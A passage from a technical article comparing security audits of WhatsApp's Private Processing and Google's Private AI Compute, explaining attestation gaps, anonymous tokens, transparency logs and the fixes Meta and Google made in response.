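Both firms reported this weakness but gave it very different ratings. Hess and colleagues rated it high severity and noted separately that it was difficult to exploit. NCC Group's reviewers also rated the potential damage high, but gave the weakness a low combined score.

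### Reports that never went stale

The published RA-TLS design that Hess and colleagues cite has the client send a random number, which the server includes in the attestation report. WhatsApp's version left out the random number (finding 7). The CVM made a new key pair every five minutes and could send the same certificate and report to any number of phones. Nothing in the report showed when the chip had signed it.

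An attacker who copied the private key out of a CVM once could therefore keep impersonating that CVM. The attacker would no longer need an AMD processor, because an ordinary server can present the stolen key and attestation report. In its later account of the audit, Trail of Bits says a single success would thus create a permanent backdoor.

Many attacks on TEEs can be carried out once but not routinely. Tampering with a chip's memory takes physical access and may be unreliable or conspicuous in a working data centre. Some side-channel attacks need millions of signatures to reveal a key. Such attacks are far easier on a machine in a quiet room than on a production server handling users' requests.

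NCC Group's reviewers found that the CVM replaced its key every five minutes but issued certificates valid for a year. They rated this low risk because they knew of no way to steal the key. Meta cut the certificates' lifetime to ten minutes.

That repair would have been weak by itself, because the CVM signs its own certificate and the attestation report covers the certificate's public key but not its dates. An attacker who has stolen the private key can write a new certificate with later dates and attach the same report.

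The reviewers also noted that the CVM kept the private key in an unencrypted file. They suggested moving key protection into a separate module, isolated from the host and the rest of the CVM. Meta accepted this risk because the file exists only in the CVM's encrypted memory and the key is short-lived.

Meta closed the gap by having the CVM include a fresh value in the attestation report. This value is the random number the client already sends at the start of every TLS connection, so Meta did not need a new message. The phone refuses the connection if its number is missing from the report. The chip now has to sign a new report for each connection, whereas before one report could serve many phones.

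### Any AMD chip would do

Attestation alone does not show who owns a chip, and the app ignored the hardware ID in AMD's certificate. It would therefore have accepted a processor that a stranger had bought and taken apart (finding 10).

Researchers have extracted the secret keys (VCEKs) of some chips by physical means, and Hess and colleagues point out that such keys are freely available online. An attacker could have used one to sign a false report for a CVM that did not exist.

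AMD offers little help with a compromised chip, because it kept issuing certificates for chips whose keys were public. Each certificate lasts seven years, and since AMD makes them on request, a new request starts another seven years.

AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates for each product, but according to Bakos Lang and colleagues it covers only the intermediate certificate, not those of individual chips. They expect the list to stay empty. Revoking the intermediate certificate would shut out every chip that depends on it, so it is a poor remedy for one compromised processor.

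NCC Group's reviewers found the same gap by examining the purpose of the outer layer of encryption, which uses Meta's own key. That layer is the only remaining obstacle for an attacker with any valid VCEK, who must also break into Meta's gateway. It stops most outsiders but is much less effective against an insider who already works on Meta's network.

The reviewers added that a thief might be able to steal the seeds from AMD's copies, without touching a chip. They also noted that physical security at Meta's data centres doesn't prevent the attack, because an attacker can use any AMD processor in the world. They rated the finding low risk, while Hess and colleagues rated it high severity.

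Both firms recommended tying the service to known chips. One way is to put a list of Meta's hardware IDs in the app. Hess and colleagues preferred a Meta-run authority that issues each approved machine a certificate containing its hardware ID. The app would compare this ID with the one in AMD's certificate. Reading the ID from the attestation report would not be enough, because altered firmware can falsify it there, just as it can falsify the patch level.

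Someone could extract a chip's key before the machine joins the service, and the chip would then be on the approved list. To guard against this, Hess and colleagues advised Meta to document each processor's chain of custody and to have security staff inspect new hardware when it arrives, watch the installation and put numbered seals on the enclosure.

Hess and colleagues advised against a seemingly simpler option, AMD's versioned loaded endorsement key (VLEK). AMD holds this key and can load it onto a customer's chips, so the signature identifies the customer rather than one processor. An attacker could extract the shared key from a single compromised chip, even in a machine that never appeared in any public record.

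Meta has partly fixed the problem. It now records the identity of a host's processor when the host first joins the service, so it can detect later hardware changes. It also publishes a hash of each VCEK certificate in a log at Cloudflare. Meta considers this sufficient because outsiders can search the log for chips whose private keys are known to be public. It plans to add cryptographic proof of the host's identity in a future design.

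Hess and colleagues recorded the finding as partially resolved. A chip's first registration does not verify where the chip came from or whether it is intact. Outsiders can see that a chip is in the log but cannot confirm that it is in one of Meta's buildings.

The log's protection for users depends on whether phones refuse chips that are missing from it. On 11 April 2025, NCC Group's reviewers recorded that Meta planned to send proof of a chip's listing with each attestation report, for the phone to check. They wrote that this would fully address their finding, but left it marked as not fixed in the meantime. The later note by Hess and colleagues describes the publishing but does not mention a check on the phone. NCC Group judged hardware attacks on the service infeasible on the condition that the log includes chip identities.

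### How the gaps reinforced each other

Hess and colleagues warn that the missing fresh value was especially serious when combined with the other gaps. They imagine Meta engineers who can change network settings but cannot reach the machines that run the service.

The app accepted any AMD chip, so these engineers could buy one and work on it in private. The app trusted the patch level in the report, so they could choose a chip with old firmware and a published flaw and pass it off as up to date. Reports never expired, so the attack had to succeed only once. Back at Meta, they could place an ordinary server between the gateway and the orchestrator. It would respond to users' phones with the stolen key, record the messages and forward them to the real service, so users would still get their summaries and notice nothing.

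None of the three repairs stops every version of this attack, because attackers can steal three different secrets. The fresh value stops attackers who have only the CVM's connection key, because they cannot get a new report signed. Attackers with a chip's VCEK can sign a new report for every phone, so the fresh value does not stop them, and the patch-level check does so only if the VCEK belongs to outdated firmware. Attackers with the chip's seed can compute the VCEK for any patch level, so neither check stops them.

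Checking the chip's identity works in all three cases, unless the compromised chip is one of Meta's own. This makes it the most important of the three repairs, and it is the one Meta only partly completed.

### Protections the client did not insist on

The guest policy lets the owner of a CVM rule out risky ways of running it. The chip's firmware enforces the policy and includes it in the attestation report, so a phone can refuse a CVM whose policy is too lax. Meta's policy prohibited debugging the CVM or moving it to another machine. Hess and colleagues listed other settings that the app could have required (finding 9).

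One setting hides the encrypted memory from the host, which could otherwise learn something from it even without the key, because the same content in the same place always encrypts to the same result. Another turns off the processor's built-in power meter, whose readings can leak secrets. A third requires a stronger encryption mode.

The app did not check two settings that restrict the hardware. One forbids memory devices attached through CXL, a newer type of connection, because these devices might let an attacker tamper with the CVM's memory. The other keeps the CVM on a single processor, because servers with two processors have a more complex memory system that may make timing attacks easier. The app also ignored a field in the attestation report that shows whether the machine had checked for memory aliasing, a trick that makes two addresses lead to the same piece of memory.

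An AMD bulletin describes PowerHooK, a software attack that recovers secrets, such as parts of encryption keys, from power readings. AMD considers it a new way to exploit known weaknesses and notes that on SEV-SNP the attack depends on access to the power meter.

Hess and colleagues rated the finding informational. They had also recommended turning off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share one processor core and makes it easier for one to spy on the other. Meta did this for the whole host and added a check to the app. It left the other settings unchanged because the Linux kernel on its hosts did not support them yet, and said it was working with vendors to add support. An app that required an unsupported setting would have refused every connection. The auditors confirmed the partial fix on 12 August 2025.

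### The graphics chip that nothing checked

In the design Meta gave to Hess and colleagues, the model CVMs also collected attestation reports from their NVIDIA GPUs, and the orchestrator verified them. The auditors found that the system neither produced nor verified these reports (finding 28).

The CVMs switched their GPUs into confidential computing mode using NVIDIA's standard management tool, but the host connects the GPU to the CVM. A dishonest engineer could therefore have attached a device that posed as a GPU in confidential mode, recorded the data and passed it to a real GPU with its protections off. The auditors rated the weakness high severity.

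Before comparing a GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values, software has to trace the GPU's identity certificate back to NVIDIA's root key and confirm that the certificate has not expired and that NVIDIA has not revoked it.

The model CVM now runs NVIDIA's verification tool before it starts the main service. Hess and colleagues had recommended placing the reference values and root certificate in the orchestrator, but Meta put the check in the model CVM. The phone therefore relies on a chain of checks in which it verifies the orchestrator, the orchestrator verifies the model CVM's software, and that software verifies the GPU. An attacker who takes over the model CVM can also defeat the GPU check.

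At the time of the fix review, the reference values were built into the CVM's image, and the repaired version did not yet check for revoked certificates. Meta planned to supply the values at runtime and to add the revocation check. Hess and colleagues recommended a separate review of GPU attestation once Meta had finished it.

NCC Group reviewed the service during some of the same months and did not report the missing check. Its reviewers describe GPU attestation as working through NVIDIA's software and cloud service. Their only finding on the subject, rated informational, was that Meta's diagrams left out the network connections from the CVMs to NVIDIA and AMD. Someone who read only that report would have had no reason to think the verification was missing.

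### New attacks and a standard in progress

Research since the audits has weakened what the patch-level check can prove. The main attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* extracts the seed from AMD's Milan processors using software alone. An attacker who has the seed can compute the VCEK for the newest patch level and sign a report that passes the repaired check. The seed is set in write-once fuses, so no update can replace it once it has been extracted.

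AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), an August security bulletin, lists updated firmware and thanks Muyan Shen, one of the researchers behind the seed attack, so it probably concerns the same work. According to a footnote, the update for Milan did not change the bootloader's patch level, so a client that checked only that number could not tell a repaired Milan chip from an unrepaired one.

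Hess and colleagues had already advised Meta in 2025 to accept only Genoa chips or later, because researchers had published cheap physical attacks on the two generations before Genoa. The seed attack is another reason to do so, and it does not require physical access.

Meta also wrote its own version of RA-TLS, the protocol that carries the attestation. Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that it put the public key and the report in the format of an ordinary certificate so that an existing TLS library could process them. The library handled the encryption, but Meta's own code had to perform every attestation-specific check. The gaps in the checks on the patch level, the chip's identity and the fresh value were all in that code.

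A shared standard would spare each company from working out the checks for itself. *Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, the page for a 2026 talk at the open-source software conference FOSDEM, reports that the IETF has formed a working group dedicated to this problem, called Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT). *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap the group wants to close, which is that TLS establishes trust in the other side's network name but gives no assurance about its software or hardware.

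The participants have not yet agreed on when attestation should happen. IETF's *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) compares attestation before, during and after the handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a TLS connection. WhatsApp's original design attested before the handshake, since the CVM had its report ready before any phone connected. The report must now contain the phone's random number, so the CVM can request the report only after the phone's first message arrives.

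Sheffer et al. (2026) propose TLS extensions that put attestation inside the handshake and work with any maker's attestation technology. Either side can attest to the other. That would suit WhatsApp's model CVMs, which prove their identity to the orchestrator but do not check the orchestrator in return.

Sardar et al. (2026) propose attesting after the handshake, in the application that uses the connection. Trail of Bits recommends this scheme because it attests to a value derived from the handshake's transcript. A client's random number identifies only what the client sent, and an attacker in the middle could copy it into a second connection. The transcript also covers the server's messages, including the key material for that connection, so a report based on it is valid only for that connection.

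By September 2026, the IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat) group had adopted one document, on goals and use cases, according to its document list. Both protocol proposals were still individual drafts, and another draft covered how to choose between such protocols.

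## WhatsApp: published promises compared with what was built

In April 2025, weeks before the launch, Meta published its promises for Private Processing. No other system, including Meta's own, would have access to users' data. Any attempt to weaken that protection would either stop the service from working or become publicly visible, and outside researchers could verify all of this. Meta also promised that attackers could not single out one user and that the service would keep no messages after a session.

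Bakos Lang and colleagues tested a longer list of seven assurances, which adds that only the user can start the process and that nobody can use the data for another purpose. They write that, ideally, Meta would have to collude with another company to break any of them. In early 2025, Meta could have broken some of them on its own. The repairs and replies described here date from April to August 2025.

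### User control

The apps' code matched the promise of user control, since a summary starts only when the user taps a button. The other people in the chat, whose messages go to the server, have no say at that moment. For sensitive chats, Meta points to its Advanced Chat Privacy setting, which should keep messages out of AI features.

This result holds only for the genuine app. An altered copy could press the button by itself and forward the summaries to someone else. Nothing on the phone certifies that the app is genuine, so users depend on the app stores. Meta hasn't published the app's source code, but considers the app publicly available because anyone can download the compiled program. Bakos Lang and colleagues say that verifying the app's behaviour from the compiled program would take a lot of work.

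Hess and colleagues excluded attacks that give different people different versions of the app from their analysis. The phone's attestation checks all run inside the app, so such an attack would defeat them.

### Privacy and purpose limitation

Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could see messages while its servers processed them, and Bakos Lang and colleagues found no way around the purpose limitation in the source code. Most of the weaknesses were in logging. Engineers need logs to diagnose faults, so logs are one of the few things that leave a CVM by design.

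A filter inside each CVM lets out only log lines that developers have approved, usually by adding a short tag. Meta's design documents said the filter would also drop any line with characters outside ASCII, the basic English character set, because they may be a sign of data that should stay inside. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that it didn't. The filter also accepted a tag anywhere in a line, even inside a longer word, so if ALLOWED_TAG were an approved tag, a line marked DEFINITELY_NOT_ALLOWED_TAG would have passed. The tags in use had square brackets that prevented this, but nothing required them. Meta had corrected both problems by 17 April 2025.

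The issue of logs on the phone was harder to resolve (finding 5). Hess and colleagues found that the iPhone app had a debugging line that recorded the user's current access token in disguised form. The Android app logged the CVM's whole reply if it carried an error code or if the app couldn't interpret it. Meta engineers with the right permissions can search such logs in plain text, and Meta keeps them for 30 or 90 days, depending on the type. A logged reply may be a harmless error message, but it could also contain a garbled summary.

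The auditors recommended tools that look for tokens and other sensitive data in the logs and alert the security team. Meta replied that it continuously invests in detecting unintended logging and relies on code review and collecting little data. The finding, rated low severity, remained unresolved.

Meta also accepted two risks that matter only once an attacker is inside the CVM. One is the unencrypted file with the RA-TLS private key, which Meta says it will explore isolating from the rest of the CVM in the longer term. The other is a writable layer over the CVM's entire file system. The start-up checks verify the files underneath, but an attacker with write access could use the writable layer to replace any program until the CVM shuts down. Bakos Lang and colleagues wanted a read-only system with a small separate area for writing. Meta replied that the attack requires privileged access,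 which its containers already restrict.

### Statelessness and forward secrecy

Neither firm found any user data that the service kept after processing. The chips also create new memory encryption keys each time a CVM starts, so copies of its encrypted memory should become useless after a restart.

Forward secrecy protects recorded traffic by having the two ends of a connection agree on a temporary key and then discard it, so an attacker who later steals the server's long-term key can't decrypt old recordings. Meta's design documents specified TLS 1.3, whose standard modes provide forward secrecy, but Hess and colleagues found that the code used TLS 1.2 with the default list of encryption methods (finding 11). The app and the server chose a forward-secret method at the time, but a future version of either might have chosen a weaker one without causing an error.

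Bakos Lang and colleagues were less concerned, as they considered version 1.2 secure enough for this design and the move to 1.3 routine modernisation. Hess and colleagues rated the finding informational, so the firms differed little in practice. The WhatsApp apps now accept only version 1.3.

Forward secrecy doesn't help against a large quantum computer, which could work out the temporary keys from the recorded start of a connection. No such machine exists yet, but an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it if one is built. The service had no post-quantum key exchange, which is designed to resist quantum computers (finding 12). Apple's iMessage and Signal had already adopted one, and Hess and colleagues asked Meta to publish a plan for doing the same.

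Meta replied that it was working on the transition for WhatsApp as a whole. It considers the attack unlikely because its system hides which user sent a request. That argument is fair for traffic recorded inside Meta's network, but weaker against the attacker the auditors describe, who records the connection of one chosen phone and so already knows whose traffic it is.

### How the service hides who is asking

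Non-targetability limits what an attacker gains from a partial break-in. An attacker who compromises a single CVM can spy on a chosen user if they can also steer that user's requests to it. Meta's design prevents steering by using the Oblivious HTTP protocol and the anonymous tokens to hide who sends each request.

With Oblivious HTTP, only Fastly's relay sees the phone's address, and the relay can't read the request. In the encryption process that Bakos Lang and colleagues describe, the phone first obtains the public key of Meta's gateway and a list of the encryption methods the gateway accepts. For each request, the phone creates a new temporary key, combines it with the gateway's key and encrypts the request with the result, so two requests from the same phone look unrelated.

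Oblivious HTTP has only the relay and the gateway, so Fastly and Meta could identify users by comparing their records. The anonymity network Tor instead sends traffic through several independent operators.

The tokens limit how often each person can use the service without revealing who is asking. Hess and colleagues give a simplified version of the mathematics, in which capital letters stand for points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add points or multiply them by a number, but nobody can feasibly recover the number from the result. The token service has a secret number *s* and a public key Y = *s*·G, where G is a publicly known point.

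1. The phone picks a random value *x* and converts it to a point H(*x*). It also picks a random number *r* and sends B = H(*x*) + *r*·G.
2. The service knows whose phone this is. It returns S = *s*·B.
3. The phone calculates T = S − *r*·Y. The parts containing *r* cancel out, which leaves T = *s*·H(*x*).
4. Later, the phone sends *x* and a hash of *x* and T through the relay. The service calculates *s*·H(*x*) itself and checks that the hashes match.

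The service saw only B in step 2, and the random *r* disguised it, so the service can't recognise *x* in step 4.

This example uses ordinary numbers to show the arithmetic, though they give no security because anyone could divide to find the secret. Let *s* = 7 and G = 2, so Y = 14. If H(*x*) = 20 and *r* = 5, the phone sends B = 30 and receives S = 210. The phone then subtracts 5 × 14 = 70 and gets T = 140, which is 7 × 20.

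### Keys that could mark one person

The tokens are anonymous only if everyone has the same public key. The WhatsApp app downloaded this key from the token service itself each time it requested a new token, about once every two days (finding 1). In the example above, dishonest engineers could have used the secret 9 for a target and 7 for everyone else, making the target's T 180 instead of 140. When a token arrived through the relay, the service could have tried both secrets, and a match with 9 would have shown that it was the target's.

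The service could also have marked a target by sending the phone a wrong value for S in step 2 (finding 2). The phone could not tell that S was wrong, and the token's later failure would have pointed to the target.

The gateway's key for Oblivious HTTP had the same weakness as the token key (finding 3). The phone fetched it daily from a Meta server, and Meta knew which user was fetching it. By giving each user a different key, Meta could have linked every request the gateway decrypted to the user who sent it. The Oblivious HTTP standard warns about this and requires applications to guard against it.

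In each of the auditors' scenarios, the engineers then sent the target's requests to a CVM they had already compromised. Hess and colleagues rated all three findings medium severity. Bakos Lang and colleagues also rated the gateway's key medium risk and counted it among their three most notable findings. They noted that a distinct key wasn't necessary. Each request states its encryption method, so Meta could have offered one group of users an unusual method and looked for it at the gateway.

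Phones now download both sets of keys from Fastly, so Meta can't choose who receives which key. Meta signs the key files, the app checks the signature against a key in its code, and the files expire quickly. Hess and colleagues point out that this requires no new trust, because Oblivious HTTP already depends on Fastly not colluding with Meta.

To stop the wrong answers, the token service now sends a mathematical proof that the same secret connects G to Y and B to S. The proof doesn't reveal the secret, and the app rejects the token if the proof fails. The proof alone wouldn't have stopped the attack with two secrets, because the target's token is consistent with the target's special key.

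Hess and colleagues advised against the alternative of publishing rotating token keys in a public log. Old and new keys have to overlap for a while, so the service could withhold the new key from one person and recognise that person by their use of the old one.

In its announcement, Meta says that phones fetch encryption keys from a third party. This had become true only recently. Bakos Lang and colleagues confirmed the repair on 11 April, less than three weeks before the announcement. Hess and colleagues also found that the production apps were using Fastly's development relay, although the code contained a separate address for production. They listed this as a code quality issue, not a vulnerability.

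### What timing and location still reveal

Two findings about non-targetability, both rated informational, remained unresolved. In finding 4, the more detailed of the two, an insider matches requests by time and place. Meta has roughly 100 edge locations, where users' traffic enters its network, and a phone normally connects through the nearest one. The app fetches a new token when the old one is nearly used up, so the time between fetching a token and first using it is fairly predictable.

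The insider could direct all summary requests from one region to a single data centre and compare logs of which users fetched tokens with logs of when anonymous requests arrived. Hess and colleagues add that the insider could reduce the number of machines in that data centre, or test a guess by sending messages to the target that lead to a summary request.

The auditors recommended that no employee both control the routing and have access to the service's logs. They also suggested randomizing the tokens' lifetimes. Meta replied that it planned to change how the app fetches and uses tokens, and that such attacks would be difficult once the service had many users.

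More users make it harder to single out one person, but the worldwide total matters less than the number of people active in one region at one time. In an invented example, if 200,000 people in a region each send one request, spread evenly over a day, about 140 send one in any given minute. At a quiet hour there might be only a few, and the insider can choose both the region and the time.

The other unresolved finding concerns data that Meta already collects about its users, such as the type of phone, the country code, connection delays and the number of messages (finding 6). Each detail could help narrow down who sent a request. Hess and colleagues didn't review this data collection in full. They reported the risk because the documents they had read didn't mention it. Meta answered that it had seen no evidence that its logs could break non-targetability and would keep reassessing the risk.

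### Enforceable guarantees

Meta promised that an attempt to weaken the protection would either make the system "fail closed", meaning stop rather than run unprotected, or become publicly discoverable. Several parts of the early 2025 system kept running instead. For example, the system continued when it had no evidence from the graphics chips.

The most direct failure was in the app's check of the transparency proof, Cloudflare's signed statement that a software version is in the log. Hess and colleagues describe a design in which the app refuses to connect without a valid proof. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the app verified a proof if it received one, and otherwise noted that it was missing and continued. An attacker could therefore have run altered software in a CVM and left out the proof. The code already contained a comment that the condition allowing this should be removed. The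 reviewers rated the potential damage high but the overall risk low, and Meta made the proof compulsory.

A similar gap affected model files and prompts (finding 23). Each CVM checked these files against the log before its main service started, but the service could start even if the check failed. A line in the start-up settings was supposed to prevent this, but Meta's tool for building CVM images ignored that part of the settings file. Hess and colleagues confirmed the gap by altering a file. After the repair, tests showed that a failed check stops the service from starting.

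The auditors found a third example in a switch that should have disabled the language model. With the switch off, one part of the orchestrator returned an error message and then sent the user's request to the model anyway. They listed the flaw under code quality because it wasn't a vulnerability in itself.

Even when a proof was present, it could come from the wrong log. Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, and each proof contains a namespace, a label that identifies the log. The app and the CVMs did not check this label (finding 20, high severity). An engineer could have entered a malicious CVM image in a test log, which had few access controls and no monitoring, and phones would have accepted the proof.

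Bakos Lang and colleagues use the term TEE type confusion for another problem caused by the same omission. If Meta later built a different attested service that handled only public data and logged every request, an attacker who controlled the network could send WhatsApp users' requests there. The phone's checks would pass because the chip would be genuine, the software approved and the proof valid, and the service would log private messages while working as intended.

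The app and the CVMs now have lists of trusted namespaces and reject proofs from any other. Bakos Lang and colleagues consider this an effective fix as long as the lists for different types of service don't overlap, which they didn't at the time. Hess and colleagues agree that it removes the most serious problem, but note that a client still can't require a specific type of CVM. They recommended adding this so that nobody could swap one trusted CVM for another.

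### Proofs that never expired

The log includes old software versions, and researchers may find a flaw in a version after its approval. The proofs carried a date, but nothing checked it (finding 21), so an insider could have restarted an old CVM with a published flaw and directed users to it. Bakos Lang and colleagues rated this medium risk, while Hess and colleagues rated it informational.

A phone can compare the date on a proof with its own clock. A CVM can't rely on its clock alone because the host controls it, and a dishonest host could turn it back until an old proof looked recent. Following a suggestion by Bakos Lang and colleagues, Meta has the phone include the current time in its request, and the CVM uses the later of that time and its own. The host can't change the phone's time because it arrives inside the encrypted connection, and turning the CVM's clock forward would only make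 more proofs look expired.

The firms report different expiry periods. Bakos Lang and colleagues recorded 90 days for every type of file on 10 April 2025. Hess and colleagues, who reviewed the repairs from 23 April, give three weeks for CVM images. Meta may have shortened the period in between. Both firms wanted shorter periods. Bakos Lang and colleagues cited about one week as common practice for web certificates, and Hess and colleagues suggested 24 hours, with Meta republishing its proofs every day.

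### What "eventual transparency" allows

A phone can check that a software version is in the log, but researchers have to examine the published version to judge whether it is malicious. Under the resulting standard, which Hess and colleagues call "eventual transparency", malicious code that runs in a Meta CVM and even reads users' messages isn't by itself a flaw in the system, as long as somebody is likely to discover it eventually. The log is therefore a deterrent, and messages could still be stolen before anyone discovers the code.

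The standard depends on outsiders being able to find malicious code, and in early 2025 they had little chance of doing so (finding 18, high severity). A CVM contained a version of Linux that mixed public packages with Meta's own compiled programs. Changing a single instruction in one program could have created a backdoor. Meta's staff compiled the CVM's boot software by hand and stored it internally, so one developer could have replaced it without a colleague's review or a lasting record.

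In the auditors' example, a developer alters the boot software so that it checks only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. The altered software still behaves normally in tests, and Meta publishes its new measurement as part of a legitimate update. Making a malicious file that matches all 32 bytes is infeasible, but matching 4 takes about four billion attempts, which a computer can make quickly. The developer can then start the approved CVM with a malicious start-up file. Hess and colleagues thought that even Meta's security engineers would be very unlikely to notice, so the system fell short even of eventual transparency.

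A reproducible build would solve much of this problem. Anyone could compile the public source code and check that the resulting binary's hash matches the one in the log. Researchers could then read the source code instead of reverse-engineering the binary, which is much harder.

Meta now builds its own programs automatically from recorded source code, keeps a list of the exact versions of outside software, and has moved to vLLM, which is open source. These changes make it harder for one employee to add something unnoticed. At the time of the last review, outsiders still couldn't rebuild a whole CVM image, so they couldn't gain full assurance from source code alone. Meta said it was working towards greater reproducibility.

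Meta had also promised to publish the CVM images, the source code of some components and a technical white paper, and to provide an in-app record of each request and the data shared. Hess and colleagues asked Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging a CVM image and releasing it, because outsiders cannot inspect the software in the meantime. If Meta has to keep a security fix secret temporarily, the researchers want an outside firm to review the change and publish its conclusion.

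Under a proposal to put applications in containers, researchers wouldn't have to examine the whole confidential virtual machine (CVM) again after each change to an application. However, the evidence would be weaker because software inside the CVM, rather than the chip, would measure the containers. Hess and colleagues, who read the design document but didn't review the finished code, warned that an application that broke out of its container could falsify that measurement. They recommended that the CVM refuse to load any container without a valid proof.

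### Private files and their names

The log also covers the models and their system prompts, which Meta shows only to security firms. The firms' review is useful only if a hash in the log identifies the exact models and prompts the CVM will use.

Meta calculated a hash for each file's contents, put these hashes in alphabetical order of the file names and hashed the resulting list. The names themselves weren't part of the calculation (finding 19). Hess and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts for the summarising model:

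| Folder | First file and its contents | Second file and its contents |
|---|---|---|
| As reviewed | summarize_long_conversations.json: "LONG PROMPT" | summarize_short_conversations.json: "SHORT PROMPT" |
| Rearranged | ignored.json: "LONG PROMPT" | summarize_long_conversations.json: "SHORT PROMPT" |

In both folders, the hash of "LONG PROMPT" comes first and the hash of "SHORT PROMPT" second, so the final hash is the same:

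SHA256( SHA256("LONG PROMPT") | SHA256("SHORT PROMPT") )

SHA256 is the hash function, and the vertical bar joins two hashes. The CVM would accept the rearranged folder and use the short prompt for long conversations.

Swapping two prompts does little harm. In the auditors' more serious scenario, an engineer adds a malicious file that the CVM doesn't appear to use, so reviewers pay it little attention. The engineer later renames the files so that the CVM loads the malicious one as its model. Hashing a single archive of the folder, including the file names, would prevent this.

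Meta left the low-severity finding unresolved. It replied that private files can't make a CVM run unmeasured code, and that code review and access controls make the attack harder. The change to a model format that stores only data supports the first claim, but it doesn't stop someone from swapping in a different model or prompt that passed the review under another name.

Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested that Meta deposit its private files with a third party, so that an investigator could establish exactly what the CVMs had been running if doubts arose later.

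### A log with one keeper

Hess and colleagues' summary refers to a public ledger that only allows additions, but their finding 27 shows that the log's cryptography did not enforce this. For each epoch (period), Cloudflare signed the current hash with a date but did not link the epoch to the one before. Cloudflare could therefore have shown one hash to a researcher following the log and a different hash for the same epoch to a researcher who arrived later. The two researchers would have had to compare every epoch to notice.

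They proposed including each epoch's hash in the calculation of the next, so that any change to an earlier epoch would alter every later hash. Two people who agreed on the latest hash would know that they agreed on the whole history. A longer-term option is a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that allows short proofs that an entry is in the log and that nobody has removed earlier entries.

Bakos Lang and colleagues objected to Meta's documents calling Cloudflare's signed statement an "inclusion proof", which normally means a proof that an entry is part of a Merkle tree. They saw signed files on Cloudflare's server but no tree. They asked Meta to use the accepted terms and to document exactly what Cloudflare signs and what a signature guarantees.

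Hess and colleagues rated the weakness "informational" because collusion between Meta and Cloudflare was out of scope. Meta replied that two separate companies would have to collude to break the system, and that future versions would let people verify the log mathematically without trusting any particular third party.

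## Google Private AI Compute: an audit of a system anchored in the provider

The WhatsApp app examines the evidence about Meta's servers itself, which is why the checks missing from it mattered so much. With Google's Private AI Compute, the phone confirms only that a server can use a certain secret key, while Google's internal systems decide which servers may use it. Anderson and colleagues reviewed the service for NCC Group and recorded 11 findings, none above medium risk. Their broader reservation was that Google as a whole organisation could still expose users' data, which no change to the code would fix.

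Ten consultants worked on the review between April and September 2025, and NCC Group published its *Public Report* (2025) on 11 November. Google promised in *Private AI Compute*, its announcement of the service, that nobody else could access a user's personal data, "not even Google".

### From the phone to Google's own chips

Private AI Compute runs Google's Gemini models. According to Google's technical brief of November 2025, these models may need data such as sound from the user's surroundings, end-to-end encrypted messages and the contents of the screen.

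A request first passes through a relay at Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's network address. It then reaches a frontend server at Google, which decrypts it and forwards it to a group of servers called the orchestration pipeline. The pipeline chooses a machine to run the model. When the answer comes back, another group of servers, the AI safety modules, checks that the answer complies with Google's policies and contains no copyrighted material.

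The frontend, the pipeline and the safety modules run on ordinary processors inside CVMs, using AMD SEV-SNP. The model runs on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for AI. Google calls this part the hardened TPU platform and says its protection is comparable to that of a typical TEE. Nobody can log in to these machines and run commands, even in an emergency. Google's servers use Google's own Titan security chip to prove what software they are running.

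AMD's hardware now helps protect TPUs in a different product. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes the TPU 8tx, a system for cloud customers in which AMD's technology checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. Key security details remain unpublished. A similar check in Private AI Compute would involve a second company, but Google would still make the chip that reads the data.

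### The chain of trust, step by step

Four internal Google systems support the service. Borg Prime assigns all computing tasks in Google's network to machines. Keystore holds cryptographic keys and uses them on behalf of approved programs. A certification authority called MPCA distributes the root public keys that servers need, and the Time Service synchronizes their clocks.

Anderson and colleagues describe how these systems establish trust:

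1. The phone's software contains a long-lived public key for the frontend. Keystore holds the matching private key.
2. A frontend server starts inside a CVM, obtains an attestation report and sends it to Borg Prime.
3. Borg Prime checks that the report comes from a genuine processor running the right software. If it does, Borg Prime gives the frontend a signed token, which expires after a limited time.
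4. When a phone connects, the frontend shows this token to Keystore. Keystore uses the private key on the frontend's behalf only if the token is valid.
5. The phone sends its request in a form that only a system able to use the private key can decrypt.
6. The frontend forwards the request through ALTS, Google's equivalent of TLS. Each server in a CVM made its own key pair when it started and got a Borg Prime token for the public key, so both ends can check each other.

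The phone and the frontend communicate through Oak Session, an open-source protocol from Google's Project Oak. It builds on Noise, a set of designs for encrypted connections. Both ends contribute temporary keys, which gives the requests forward secrecy.

Google's technical brief describes a slightly different step 4, in which Google provides the secret key to servers that pass attestation. Keeping the key in Keystore is safer, because someone who broke into a frontend could use the key through Keystore for a while but could not copy it.

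In either version, the phone never examines AMD's evidence and relies on Borg Prime to have checked it.

### What the phone gives up and what it gains

The two designs fail in different ways. This comparison covers WhatsApp's design after the repairs and Google's as the reviewers described it in 2025.

| Situation | WhatsApp | Google |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider signs a false report with a key stolen from an AMD chip | The phone may accept it, because Meta only partly fixed its check on who owns the chip | The report is no use without a Borg Prime token |
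| The operator starts software that is not on the approved list | The phone refuses to connect | Borg Prime should refuse a token, but the phone can't tell if it issued one anyway |
| A new flaw in AMD's firmware requires a higher minimum version | Meta has to update the app, which can take up to three months to reach users | Google can change the rule on its own servers |

Google's design avoids many of the problems that the auditors found at WhatsApp. Meta had to write every attestation check into apps for two kinds of phone, and a missing check affected everyone who had installed that version. Google can keep the checks in one place and correct them there. It also knows which machines it owns, which a phone cannot easily verify.

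The drawback is that users have to trust Google about the result. At Meta, a dishonest engineer would have to produce evidence that passes the phone's checks, and outsiders can study the app to see what it accepts. At Google, a manipulated decision by Borg Prime would leave no trace on the phone.

Because the key is long-lived, a stolen copy would also stay useful for longer than one from WhatsApp's CVMs, which replace their keys every few minutes. Anyone who copied the frontend's private key out of Keystore could impersonate the service to every phone that had the matching public key, until Google replaced that public key in the phone's software.

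### Why Google keeps the power to expose data

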